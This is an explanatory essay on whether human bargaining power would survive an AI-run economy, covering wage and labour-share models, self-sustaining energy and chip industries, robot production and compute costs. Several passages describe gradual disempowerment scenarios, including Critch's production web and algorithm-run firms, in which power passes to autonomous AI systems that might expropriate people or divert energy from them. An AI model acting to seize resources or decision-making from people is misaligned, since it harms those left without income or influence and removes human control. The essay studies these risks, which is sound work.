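# Would an AI-run economy still need people? Labour, energy, chips and human bargaining power

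## What human bargaining power is and why AI might end it

Most people get their income, and part of their say in politics, from being needed. An employer who cannot fill a shift raises the pay, and a government short of soldiers or revenue makes concessions. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if you refused to cooperate. Artificial intelligence might end that power if machines can do the work people do now, including generating electricity and making chips. Some economists and AI researchers expect that nobody running such an economy would have a use for most people, who could end up without the means to live. Others reply that the powerful have often left unproductive groups alone, and that property, law or a shortage of computing power would protect people.

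### What employers and states need from people

People have bargaining power because employers need their labour and their spending, and they can withhold both. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). People can strike, boycott or take a job elsewhere, and often the possibility that they might is enough to win concessions. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of Silicon Valley firms that do their engineers' laundry and serve them free meals because competitors would otherwise hire them away.

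Besides work, states need taxes, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law without force. Even dictatorships need people to staff the police, and those officers can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, trace part of the spread of public schooling and political rights to this dependence. On their account, a government that cares little for its citizens may still treat them decently because it would be weaker otherwise.

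Workers who are indispensable as a group can still have very little power if each one is easy to replace. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek points out that medieval farming needed human labour, yet most labourers earned barely enough to eat. Land was the scarce input, so the lords who held it had the power, while the population grew until one more worker produced about as much as he consumed. With the Industrial Revolution, people could build machines faster than the population grew, so labour became the scarce input and living standards in advanced countries rose roughly twentyfold.

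Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this idea mathematically. A human population and an AI population divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. An AI that cares nothing for people gains only the remaining fraction, 1 − θ, from their cooperation, so it will give up at most that share of the resources to get it. People need some minimum share to be as well off as they were before AI. In Mohseni's calculations this share is 1/s, where AI has made resources in human hands s times more productive. If s is 10, people need a tenth, so a bargain that benefits both sides can exist only while θ is below 0.9. At θ = 1 no such bargain exists, however large s becomes.

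Even below that threshold, people may do badly. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for people this could be less than they had before AI, for instance if they had since lost land or energy to it. Besides the leverage people get from withholding something useful, as in a strike, Mohseni counts the leverage they get from being able to harm the other side, as in a revolt. This second kind can outlast the first, but it also weakens if the damage people can do stays the same while the AI's output grows.

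### The economic terms

Suppose a café pays its baristas a wage of $18 an hour, and one more barista would let it earn another $25 an hour after the cost of beans and milk. That $25 is the barista's marginal product, the extra output from adding one worker while everything else stays the same. The owner gains from hiring as long as the marginal product is above the wage, so a barista whose marginal product falls to $5 cannot expect to keep earning $18.

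The espresso machine is capital, which means something people have made to produce other things. Economists also use the word for the money that buys such things. If the café has $10,000 left at the end of the month after paying its suppliers, and $6,000 of that goes to the staff, its labour share is 60%. A country's labour share is the part of national income that pays for work rather than going to owners of capital and land. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. When a barista spends an hour on the accounts, the opportunity cost is the coffee the café would otherwise have sold in that hour.

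One definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), from OpenAI's charter, is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. The argument about bargaining power depends on a stronger version, AI that can do *all* such work, given enough computing power and machines to control. In the café, it would keep the accounts and negotiate the lease, and with a robot body it would also steam the milk and unblock the sink. The physical tasks matter because the majority of jobs have an important physical component, according to Korinek, who estimates that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy, depending on how one measures it.

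### The argument in five claims

The case that AI would end human bargaining power, and that people would suffer for it, consists of five claims.

1. Machines can do all the work, including physical work.
2. The industries that the machines run need no human customers.
3. Wages fall below what a person needs to live.
4. People lose their political influence.
5. Nobody who holds power then has a reason to spare resources for them.

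Any of these can be false even if all the earlier ones are true, and the consequences differ depending on where the chain breaks.

If machines can do almost all the work, the little that still needs people may be very valuable. Korinek gives the example of a product that takes a hundred steps to make. If ninety-nine are automated, the last one still limits output, which gives leverage to whoever can perform it. He adds that producers can usually find a way around a bottleneck, at least partly, so a remaining human task protects people only if it is hard to work around. It must also be a task that few people can do. In Mohseni's model, when several identical groups can supply the same input, they bid the price down until each gets no more than it would have had with no deal.

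The claim about customers sounds the strangest, since companies seem to exist to sell things to people. The blogger Scott Alexander offered a simple counterexample in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*: a mining-robot company that buys steel and sells robots, and a steel company that buys robots and sells steel. The two could expand indefinitely without human buyers. Alexander doubted that anything like this would arise except by accident, because people found the first companies to serve people, later companies serve those companies, and the final owners should therefore be human. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, modelled humans and machines alike as entities that supply labour and absorb output to maintain themselves and multiply. Total output in his model equals what humans absorb plus what machines absorb, and he found that an economy with only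 the machine part is feasible. This answers the objection that production without human consumers is impossible, but leaves open whether anyone would build such an economy.

Wages can fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to live, even when people can still do useful work. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a farm example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre therefore means giving up 5 ton-miles of hauling if the horse does it and 10 if the tractor does, so a farmer who has both should let the horse do some of the ploughing. With three acres to plough, giving one to the horse frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse's feed and stabling cost, the farmer is better off without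 the horse. The corresponding worry for people is that competition pulls the wage for a job towards the cost of the machine that can do it, which may be less than the price of food and housing.

A person with no wage may still have an income from owning machines. The economist Wassily Leontief gave the example of an Iowa farm family, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Around 1932 the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week and lived on what amounted to wages. By 1982 machines did most of the work, and the family lived far better because it owned them. But *Automation and Job Loss* adds that agriculture's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over the same half-century, so most of the family's neighbours had left farming.

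People could also keep their political influence after losing their wages. The claim that they would lose it depends on elections, courts and the threat of unrest losing their force once a government can collect revenue and staff its army without the public. Leontief instead expected people who could no longer sell their work to use their votes to secure a share of the output.

People could lose their bargaining power without being harmed. Mohseni accepts that an AI which can get what it wants without touching anything people have could leave them as well off as before. The danger in the last claim comes from competition for things that nobody can make more of. Korinek likewise argues that scarcity of inputs that cannot be reproduced, such as land or energy, endangers humanity. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett takes the wage claim seriously but resists the last one. Drago and Laine quote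 his guess of a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will crash below subsistence before 2045, and 2 in 3 before 2125. But according to Mohseni, Barnett has also argued that an AI with no need of humans has less reason to harm them.

### Human owners and autonomous AI systems

"Nobody who holds power" can be read in two ways. It may refer to the people who own or control the AI, such as shareholders, executives, officials and heads of state. Drago and Laine focus mainly on this case, in which the AI does what its owners tell it to and the problem is the owners' incentives. This economy still has human customers, but very few, and they might want rockets, territory or security against rivals while the shops that served everybody else close.

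Power may instead pass to the AI systems themselves, even without a robot uprising. Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex describes a hypothetical battery company that replaces its inventor, then its workers, then its chief executive with software, each time for sound business reasons. Eventually an algorithm-run fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push in this direction, because firms that insist on close human supervision would lose ground to firms that hand decisions over to AI. People might keep their legal titles long after they had stopped making the decisions.

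If human owners hold the power, history is a reasonable guide, because there is a long record of how rulers and landlords have treated people whose work they did not want. Owners also have relatives and reputations, and some have consciences. History helps much less with autonomous AI systems, where a great deal depends on whether developers succeed at alignment, which means getting an AI's goals to match what people want. Mohseni's model uses the same equations for both cases. If AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it, and the term for how much the AI cares about humans becomes a term for how much those controllers care about everyone else. In one computed example, a small group controls an input that the AI cannot do without. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while the rest of the population comes to rely on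 goodwill much earlier.

### History of the idea and the opposing view

Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for a method of tracing what industries buy from one another, was comparing workers with horses by 1966. Tractors and motor vehicles had by then displaced most American working horses. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's had. He expected the politics to differ. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and in a democracy they can vote. US unemployment was above 10% when he returned to the theme in September 1982, but the steady rise he feared did not come, and the comparison fell out of favour with economists. Alexander's 2016 essay added that customers might disappear along with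 workers, and Korinek's 2018 model showed that a machine-only economy was at least coherent. Two works extended the argument to politics in 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* described a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and *The Intelligence Curse* compared governments that live off AI with governments that live off oil.

Opponents dispute different steps of this argument. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that well-paid work for people remains possible however good AI gets, though he does not call it certain. He relies on comparative advantage, which means being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else, even if the other does it better. While computing power is limited, using it for one job means giving up another. But Smith allows that if energy can be turned into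 more computing power, it could be profitable to starve people in order to run more AI. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the legal right to make contracts and hold property, so that peaceful trade with humans benefits them more than conflict. They exclude the most capable systems from their argument, since these might need nothing from humans and have nothing to fear from them. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that AIs with their own property would hesitate to expropriate humans, because others could use the precedent against them.

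## Whether energy, chip and robot industries could run without people

The argument's first two claims, both about production, are that machines can do all the work and that the industries they run need no human customers. Both would be true of industries that had reached self-sustaining production, meaning that they make all of one another's inputs and need no human labour. Individual companies could still buy what they need, as when a power station buys turbines and the turbine maker buys steel, provided that every supplier in the chain belongs to the group.

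### Companies that supply one another

The simplest case is the Slate Star Codex example of a robot maker and a steelmaker that supply each other. Real robots also need chips, motors and electricity, and Alexander admitted that he could not tell whether a whole economy's worth of industries might supply one another in this way. He did suggest how it could happen by accident. Suppose a hundred companies stand between a mine and the people who eventually use its metal, and each company's goals differ slightly from what the next one wants. Those differences could add up until the mine was doing something nobody would have asked for. He gave a small real example, in which two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million.

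In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition, rather than an accident, could lead to industries that run without people. In his scenario, software first advises managers and then replaces most of them, and companies that hold back lose business to faster rivals. Highly automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, with robots that can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can make whatever they need, and Critch calls the result a production web. Its last human workers leave with generous retirement packages. The web also sells the public plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard for anyone to prove harm in court.

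Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate along with everybody else. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever produces faster, and it makes little difference which job goes first. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may push back. These are good reasons to expect the web to form more slowly than in the story, but they would not stop it from working once it existed. Whether it could work depends partly on whether the industries can make more than they use up.

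### An example with two industries

Suppose there are only two industries, energy and chips, with these needs:

| To make one unit of | Energy used up | Chips used up |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chips | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In each cycle, the industries put everything they made last time into making more. If they start with 173 units of energy and 100 of chips, they can make 464 units of energy and 268 of chips. Making the new energy takes about 93 units of energy and 46 of chips, and making the new chips takes about 80 and 54, which uses up everything the industries started with. Both outputs grow to about 2.7 times their starting amounts. Another cycle takes them to 1,244 and 718.

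The growth factor comes from the largest eigenvalue of the table. Let *e* and *c* be this cycle's output of energy and chips, and suppose both grow by the same factor *g*. Next cycle's production has to use exactly what is available:

0.2*ge* + 0.3*gc* = *e*

0.1*ge* + 0.2*gc* = *c*

With λ standing for 1/*g*, the equations have a solution other than zero output only if (0.2 − λ)² = 0.03, which makes λ about 0.37 or 0.03. These are the table's two eigenvalues. The smaller one would require a negative amount of one product, so λ must be about 0.37, which makes *g* about 2.7. If the largest eigenvalue were above 1, the industries would use up more than they made and the loop would run down.

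If each unit of energy also takes an hour of human work, and people can supply 1,000 hours per cycle, energy output can never pass 1,000 units, a limit it would hit in the second cycle. Chip output stops growing soon afterwards, because making the next 1,000 units of energy takes 200 units, and the remaining 800 are enough for only about 2,667 units of chips. If the human work is in the chip industry instead, chip output stops growing at 1,000 units. Chipmaking uses 200 of those, and the other 800 can support at most 8,000 units of energy. A fixed need for people in either industry therefore stops both from growing.

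The need for human workers could still shrink. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy in which people must still do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. In the example, cutting the human work in a unit of energy from an hour to three minutes raises the production limit from 1,000 units to 20,000. The industries would reach that limit about three cycles later, and Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. He also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if those jobs take years of training.

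People's bargaining power would depend on how close production is to the ceiling. Well below it, more people want work than the industries can use, so they compete for the few jobs left. At the ceiling, one more hour of work allows another 20 units of energy, so anyone who can supply that hour can demand high pay.

### The same calculation for the US economy

The example leaves out durable equipment. A chip plant uses up electricity and chemicals, but it also needs a building and long-lasting machines, which have to be made before it can produce any chips. In the series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder adds this equipment and how fast it wears out to official tables of what 398 American industries buy from one another. The tables come from Leontief's method, which military planners later used to study how fast industry could mobilise for war. Binder uses them to calculate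 how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work by today's methods and all output went into expansion.

If labour cost nothing, output would double in about 1.1 years. Paying for robots and computing power would raise this only to 1.2 years if robot bodies cost $30,000 each and one server did the mental work of more than a hundred workers. If the robots cost ten times as much and the work took ten times the computing power, doubling would take 2.1 years. A tenfold increase in computing power is fairly small, because the estimate Binder uses for matching a human brain has a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000. He accepts that growth could slow badly if AI needed a thousand times more computing power than he assumes, though he expects falling costs to solve this before long.

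The conclusion that chipmaking would not delay the whole expansion is also open to dispute. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chipmaking might become the bottleneck by the fourth doubling if not the first, because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chip plants are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that it could make up for long delays by building more of them, but he had not examined chipmaking separately.

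Industry buys some things only because people work in it, such as lunches for mining staff, cabs for truck drivers, and desks and payroll systems for head offices. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes these costs and adapts production methods to cheap robot labour, which reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is more confident about removing these costs than about most of the other changes. If he is right about them, people in an automated factory would slow it down even if they worked for free.

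All of these figures assume AI that can do every job. In a note introducing Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

### Who would buy the products?

Binder's fastest-growing economy makes very little for households. Machinery rises from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from under 5% to almost 20%. One reader of the series asked "who is buying a car every other day?" because they could not see where demand would come from if the economy kept doubling.

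Companies can be one another's customers. If a mining firm spends $10 million on robots, the robot maker has $10 million in sales, just as it would if households had bought them. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, according to Binder. If that share fell to one-fifth, investment in factories, power stations and machines could make up the difference, so total sales would not have to fall. Korinek's model of a machine-only economy gives the same result.

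That explains how the sales could add up, but somebody still has to want the factories. Today investors build them to sell things later and spend the profits. Other readers suggested that whoever controlled the AI might be in an arms race or might want to remake the world to fit an ideology, and that neither project has a natural limit. The first reader found these scenarios too specific and doubted that ordinary growth leads to a solar system full of "ever larger statues of the great leader".

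Military competition could also push countries to reinvest their output rather than consume it. Suppose two countries start level and could each grow at 80% a year, compounded continuously, if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other consumes half its output, the first will have about twice the production of the second within two years. A government that would rather spend on its citizens may feel it has to reinvest instead. Most of the economy would not have to take part at the start. In a simple model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors put 0.1% of GDP a year into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about twelve years.

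Another objection is that an industry serving only itself is a bubble. Investors who buy shares in a robot company because it sells to other robot companies will eventually want to spend their gains, and if there is no final customer, prices collapse. On this view, AI without desires would have no preference between running and being switched off, so human wants must drive the economy, and sectors that serve only themselves would fail one by one before they could form a loop. The objection is plausible for investors who hold shares to sell them, but much weaker for an owner who wants the products, such as a government building drones, because that owner doesn't need a buyer. It also fails if the AI systems have goals that more factories would serve.

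The economist Robert Murphy replied to Alexander in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the free-market think tank FEE. He argued that prices always trace back to the final customer. Because people enjoy wine, bottlers will pay for grapes, and so farmers will pay to rent a vineyard. A company that serves no final customer fails the test of profit and loss. This shows that production follows the wishes of whoever has money to spend. Murphy preferred the word "customer" to "consumer" because charities and churches buy things too. By the same reasoning, the final customer could be an army, or an AI company whose only aim was growth.

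Murphy also thought the robot and steel loop would earn no return, because a robot would always have to be worth the same amount of steel. That is true if each company only replaces what it uses. The energy and chip industries in the example get back 2.7 units for every one they put in, so their owners would have plenty to reinvest.

Murphy's strongest point in his blog post *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) is about ownership. If people own the iron ore, robots cannot multiply without their consent. When a reader suggested that efficient robots could buy the land and ore, Murphy answered that an owner would first have to decide to stop giving the robots orders, which would hardly happen by accident. But a mine owner who sells ore to an automated steelworks has consented, and that consent does not help people who own no mine.

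Self-sustaining production could still provide for people. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double about every 20 months, and the goods and services going to people would double just as fast. He claims only that growth would no longer depend on supplying them.

### From human workers to robot factories

The change to such an economy would take time, and demand for human labour might rise while it was under way. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, divides the process into three stages.

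In the first, AI directs human workers. AI can do cognitive work before there are enough robots to do physical work, so office workers move into manual jobs. Software monitors each worker through a phone's camera and microphone and gives advice as they work. Forethought estimates that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as well organised, with twice as many people doing physical work. Multiplying these factors and rounding gives about a tenfold rise in output.

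The tenfold estimate looks high because Forethought bases the gain from better organisation on the gap between top and average firms, and AI could close only part of that gap. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants to things AI could fix, such as management, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error.

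In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought estimates their initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. At that rate, physical capital might double in two years, or in one if AI ran manufacturing better. The second considers a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night, doing $240,000 worth of manual work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, so Forethought raises the estimate to about a year. Elsewhere, the same appendix gives "a few years", which suggests how rough these estimates are.

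Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. In the third stage, tiny machines would build things at a molecular scale and double in number in days or weeks. The evidence for this is that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These examples show that complicated organisms can reproduce quickly, but an industrial economy would also have to build things like power stations.

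Energy would probably be the slowest industry to expand. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from today's American economy, holds household consumption constant and puts everything else into growth. Machinery and metal output double within months because so little of either exists compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity and other utilities take about four years to double, since the industry is already large and power stations are expensive to build. The next doubling takes about two years.

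Human labour could become more valuable for part of this time. Investors would be bidding for construction workers and machinery before there were enough robots to do the work, and Binder thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories while the boom lasted. Those workers could bargain hard for a few years, until the machines they were building could replace them.

### Humanoid robots or specialised machines

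Binder and Forethought often use humanoids to estimate costs, although both expect other designs to replace them. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the idea of humanoids building humanoids is misleading from the start. Humanoids fill jobs designed for people, and factories already do most of their work with simpler machines.

Drexler's *Toward deep automation* considers a product that takes 1,000 separate motions to make. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots that each make the whole product, or a line of 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion and pass the product on. If a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. A single dexterous robot hand cost €110,000 in 2022.

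Lines like this are expensive because engineers have to design many special parts. Drexler expects AI to do that design work, and computer-controlled cutting machines and 3D printers to make the parts. He cites a Chinese company whose chess-playing robot would have sold for around $40,000 because of its arm. The company says using AI for some of the engineering brought the cost down to $1,000.

Assembling an unusual machine for the first time takes manual skill and improvisation, and Drexler considers it among the hardest jobs to automate. He also calls it one of the least important, because a factory needs it only occasionally and people can do it until machines can. A small crew of these workers could delay a new factory by refusing to work, but existing factories would keep running. They would have the most leverage in an economy that doubled every year, because it would always be building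 new factories.

### How much work people still do in 2026

Robots that could replace factory workers in general do not yet exist in useful numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the machines could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or marketing. Factories also took delivery of about 570,000 robotic arms, an older and far more practical technology whose output has been doubling only about every eight years.

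Software limits robots more than hardware does. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines, so hardware can do skilled work under competent control. Binder reported in August 2026 that AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. He also called current AI agents endearingly clumsy, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

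Making robots also takes people. The American company Agility plans to employ 500 people at a plant with a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million a year worldwide would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest factories. Around 40,000 people would build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. Each operating worker would therefore account for roughly 80 to 250 robots a year.

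Those are small numbers for an industry that could replace millions of workers, and most of the jobs would not need advanced skills, so employers could train replacements while the factories were being built. A strike in final assembly would therefore be easier to break than one further up the supply chain. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, called reducers, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Suppliers now make enough suitable reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none went to other uses. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, with human engineers, managers and factory workers still doing the work.

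## What people would earn if machines could do every job

Even if machines could do every job, there would not be enough machine time to do all of them, so Noah Smith thinks there could still be paid work for people. It is harder to say whether that work would pay enough to live on.

### The doctor's appointment

In Smith's example in Noahpinion, a fixed amount of compute (computing capacity for running AI) lets an AI do either $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor can do $200 worth of medicine in that time. The AI is the better doctor, but each hour it spends with a patient costs $2,000 in lost engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human treats the patient, together they produce $2,200 an hour.

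This works only while the AI has more valuable work to do than seeing patients. Suppose chipmakers add so much compute that the next engineering project is worth only $500. An hour of the AI's time then costs about $500, so a patient who buys a $1,000 appointment with it comes out $500 ahead. The human doctor's appointment is worth $200, so she would have to pay the patient $300 to compete. But if five appointments with her do as much good as one with the AI, she can charge up to $100 for each, a fifth of the AI's price. Either way, she earns less than the $200 she did before.

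Comparative advantage shows how to divide jobs to get the most output, but it does not set the wage. The farm horse in the earlier example had a comparative advantage in ploughing and still could not earn enough to cover its feed. Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it for medicine rises without limit. If income per person reached $10 million, he writes, no rich person would hesitate to pay $2,000 to see a doctor. But the total value of AI can grow enormously without making each extra unit of compute more valuable, because there is so much more compute.

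Even the claim that people would find some paid work has exceptions. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to the first version of Smith's post, points out that most jobs use up something valuable. A person who drives a delivery van keeps an AI from using it and crashes it more often than an AI would. Explaining a task to a person may also take longer than having an AI do it. One reader answered that people would be much cheaper than AI, whose time would be very valuable elsewhere. That is true of many jobs, but a low wage can't make up for other costs that exceed what the job brings in. If the doctor occupies a room that would otherwise rent for $250 an hour, her $200 appointment loses money even if she works for free.

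### A wage equal to the cost of replacement

To find out what people would earn, Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, builds a model in which people and compute can do the same work. For each kind of work, such as nursing or bookkeeping, the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the hours people spend on it, *Q* is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one hour of human work. If α is 10 for bookkeeping, 50 units of compute do as much as five hours of a bookkeeper's time.

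In this model, AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, though it may be very large. This includes physical work, for which Restrepo treats *Q* as a bundle of compute and energy that runs machines, and therapy, because he thinks enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He assumes that total compute grows without limit and that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

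He then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if there is more of that work or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it, at a price that stays within bounds. His examples of work that might be supplementary are restaurants, hotels, the arts, the courts and academic economics.

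Machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose engineering and medicine were both bottlenecks, and AI did all the engineering while people did all the medicine. Engineering would grow along with compute, but medicine would stay limited to what the population could supply. The price of medicine would rise until it was worth moving some compute into it. Smith's division of labour between the doctor and the AI would therefore not last as compute grew. Restrepo compares this to trade between a small country and a huge one, where the huge country ends up making both goods and its costs determine their prices.

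Once compute can be used for all the bottleneck work, human labour and compute simply add together. An hour of someone's work contributes as much as the α units of compute that could replace it. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + human work measured in compute)

where *A* is what one more unit of compute adds to output. The wage is *A* × α, because above that price an employer would use compute instead. Someone who can do several jobs earns most in the one that takes the most compute to replace. Supplementary work that stays with people adds a separate amount to output, but it pays less than *A* × α. If it paid more, companies would automate it.

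### An example with 200 workers

Suppose one unit of output takes an hour of design and an hour of assembly, and 200 people can do either. Replacing an hour of design takes 3 units of compute, and replacing an hour of assembly takes 1. If everyone works for an hour, the results are:

| Who can do the work | Compute | Output | Wage per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% |
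| Machines can design, only people can assemble | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 100% |
| Machines can do both | 1,000 | 400 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
| Machines can do both | 10,000 | 2,650 | 0.75 | 5.7% |

With no machines, 100 people design and 100 assemble, so they make 100 units. Once machines can design, everyone moves to assembly and output doubles to 200 units. The designs take only 600 of the 1,000 units of compute. Because some compute is left over, it costs nothing, and each worker earns the whole unit they assemble.

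Then engineers find a way to automate assembly. Making a unit by machine takes 4 units of compute, so *A* is a quarter. People go back to design, where each of them saves 3 units of compute an hour and so earns three-quarters of a unit of output. Output doubles again, but the wage falls by 25%. Ten times as much compute then raises output to 2,650 without changing the wage.

A general strike would stop all production in the second row. In the last row it would reduce output by about 6%, and the owners would save exactly as much in wages as they lost in production. These workers earn more than they did before the machines existed, but they have almost no bargaining power. Restrepo makes the same comparison at the end of his chapter. He writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, while in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

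### Higher wages and a smaller share

In the example, people earn 0.75 with full automation and 0.5 with no machines. Restrepo proves that, in general, total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no AI. Suppose one worker in a thousand moved to a zone without AI and worked there as people used to. They would produce what they earned in the old economy, and the AI economy would lose output equal to what they earn now. If competitive markets already maximise total output, the move cannot raise it, so present wages cannot be lower than the old ones.

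The proof compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. In *Discussion*, a published commentary on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find it much less certain that workers would gain from further automation. The table illustrates their point, since the wage falls from 1 to 0.75 between the second and third rows. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that people would still earn what their work adds to output if the owners of AI had overwhelming political power.

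The result covers only the total, so some workers could lose badly while others gained. It also depends on labour and compute being the only scarce inputs. People in the AI-free zone would need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid them. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, but people who own no land might not share in that gain. Smith's warning that AI could price people out of energy is a version of the same problem.

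In a more hopeful version of the model, AI does scientific research, and the resulting technology makes every unit of compute and every hour of human work more productive. Restrepo's equation for this case implies that wages keep rising with technology. The labour share still goes to zero because compute grows as well, but the economy would grow faster than that share fell, so people could live well on what they earned.

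### What it would cost to replace a worker

None of this determines whether *A* × α would be above the subsistence wage, but the price of compute allows a rough answer. Restrepo gives estimates of the human brain's computing power ranging from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, although in another passage the range starts at 10¹⁶. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates Nvidia's H100, the standard unit for AI chips, at a performance that works out at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so matching a brain would take between half an H100 and 500 of them.

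OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the company had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the start of that year and 1.7 million at the end. Dividing the spending by the average of those two figures, and by the hours in a year, gives about $1.70 per H100-hour. At that price, the compute to replace a worker would cost about 90 cents an hour at the low end of the brain estimates and nearly $900 at the high end. A wage of 90 cents an hour is too low to live on in a rich country, and hardly anyone earns $900 an hour today.

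So AGI alone does not imply wages below subsistence. The range is enormous, and matching the brain's raw computing power is only a stand-in for doing a particular job, which might take much more or much less. Replacing a plumber would also require a robot body, which would raise what a human plumber could charge. But AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate $900 would fall to $9 in less than 18 years. Wages could hold up only if better technology kept making each operation more valuable.

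### How much compute would take most of the income?

The same estimates put a limit on the labour share. If labour and compute are the only inputs and people earn at most what it costs to replace them, the labour share cannot be higher than

human compute / (human compute + machine compute)

If five billion workers can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they can do 5 × 10²⁴. Restrepo puts the world's installed compute at 10²¹ operations a second, so people could keep up to 99.98% of income. For that limit to fall to 1%, machines would need 99 times as much computing power as people, or about 5 × 10²⁶ operations a second, which is roughly 500,000 times the installed amount. If each worker can do 10¹⁸ operations a second, machines would need about 500 million times the installed amount.

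Restrepo's figure of 10²¹ is too low because it comes from an estimate for early 2023. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Those in use could do about 3 × 10²² operations a second, some 30 times Restrepo's figure. According to a headline on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in November 2026, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. If the total capacity sold also grew that much in 2026, it would reach about 10²³ operations a second by the end of the year. These figures use the chips' rated speeds for low-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that real performance can differ.

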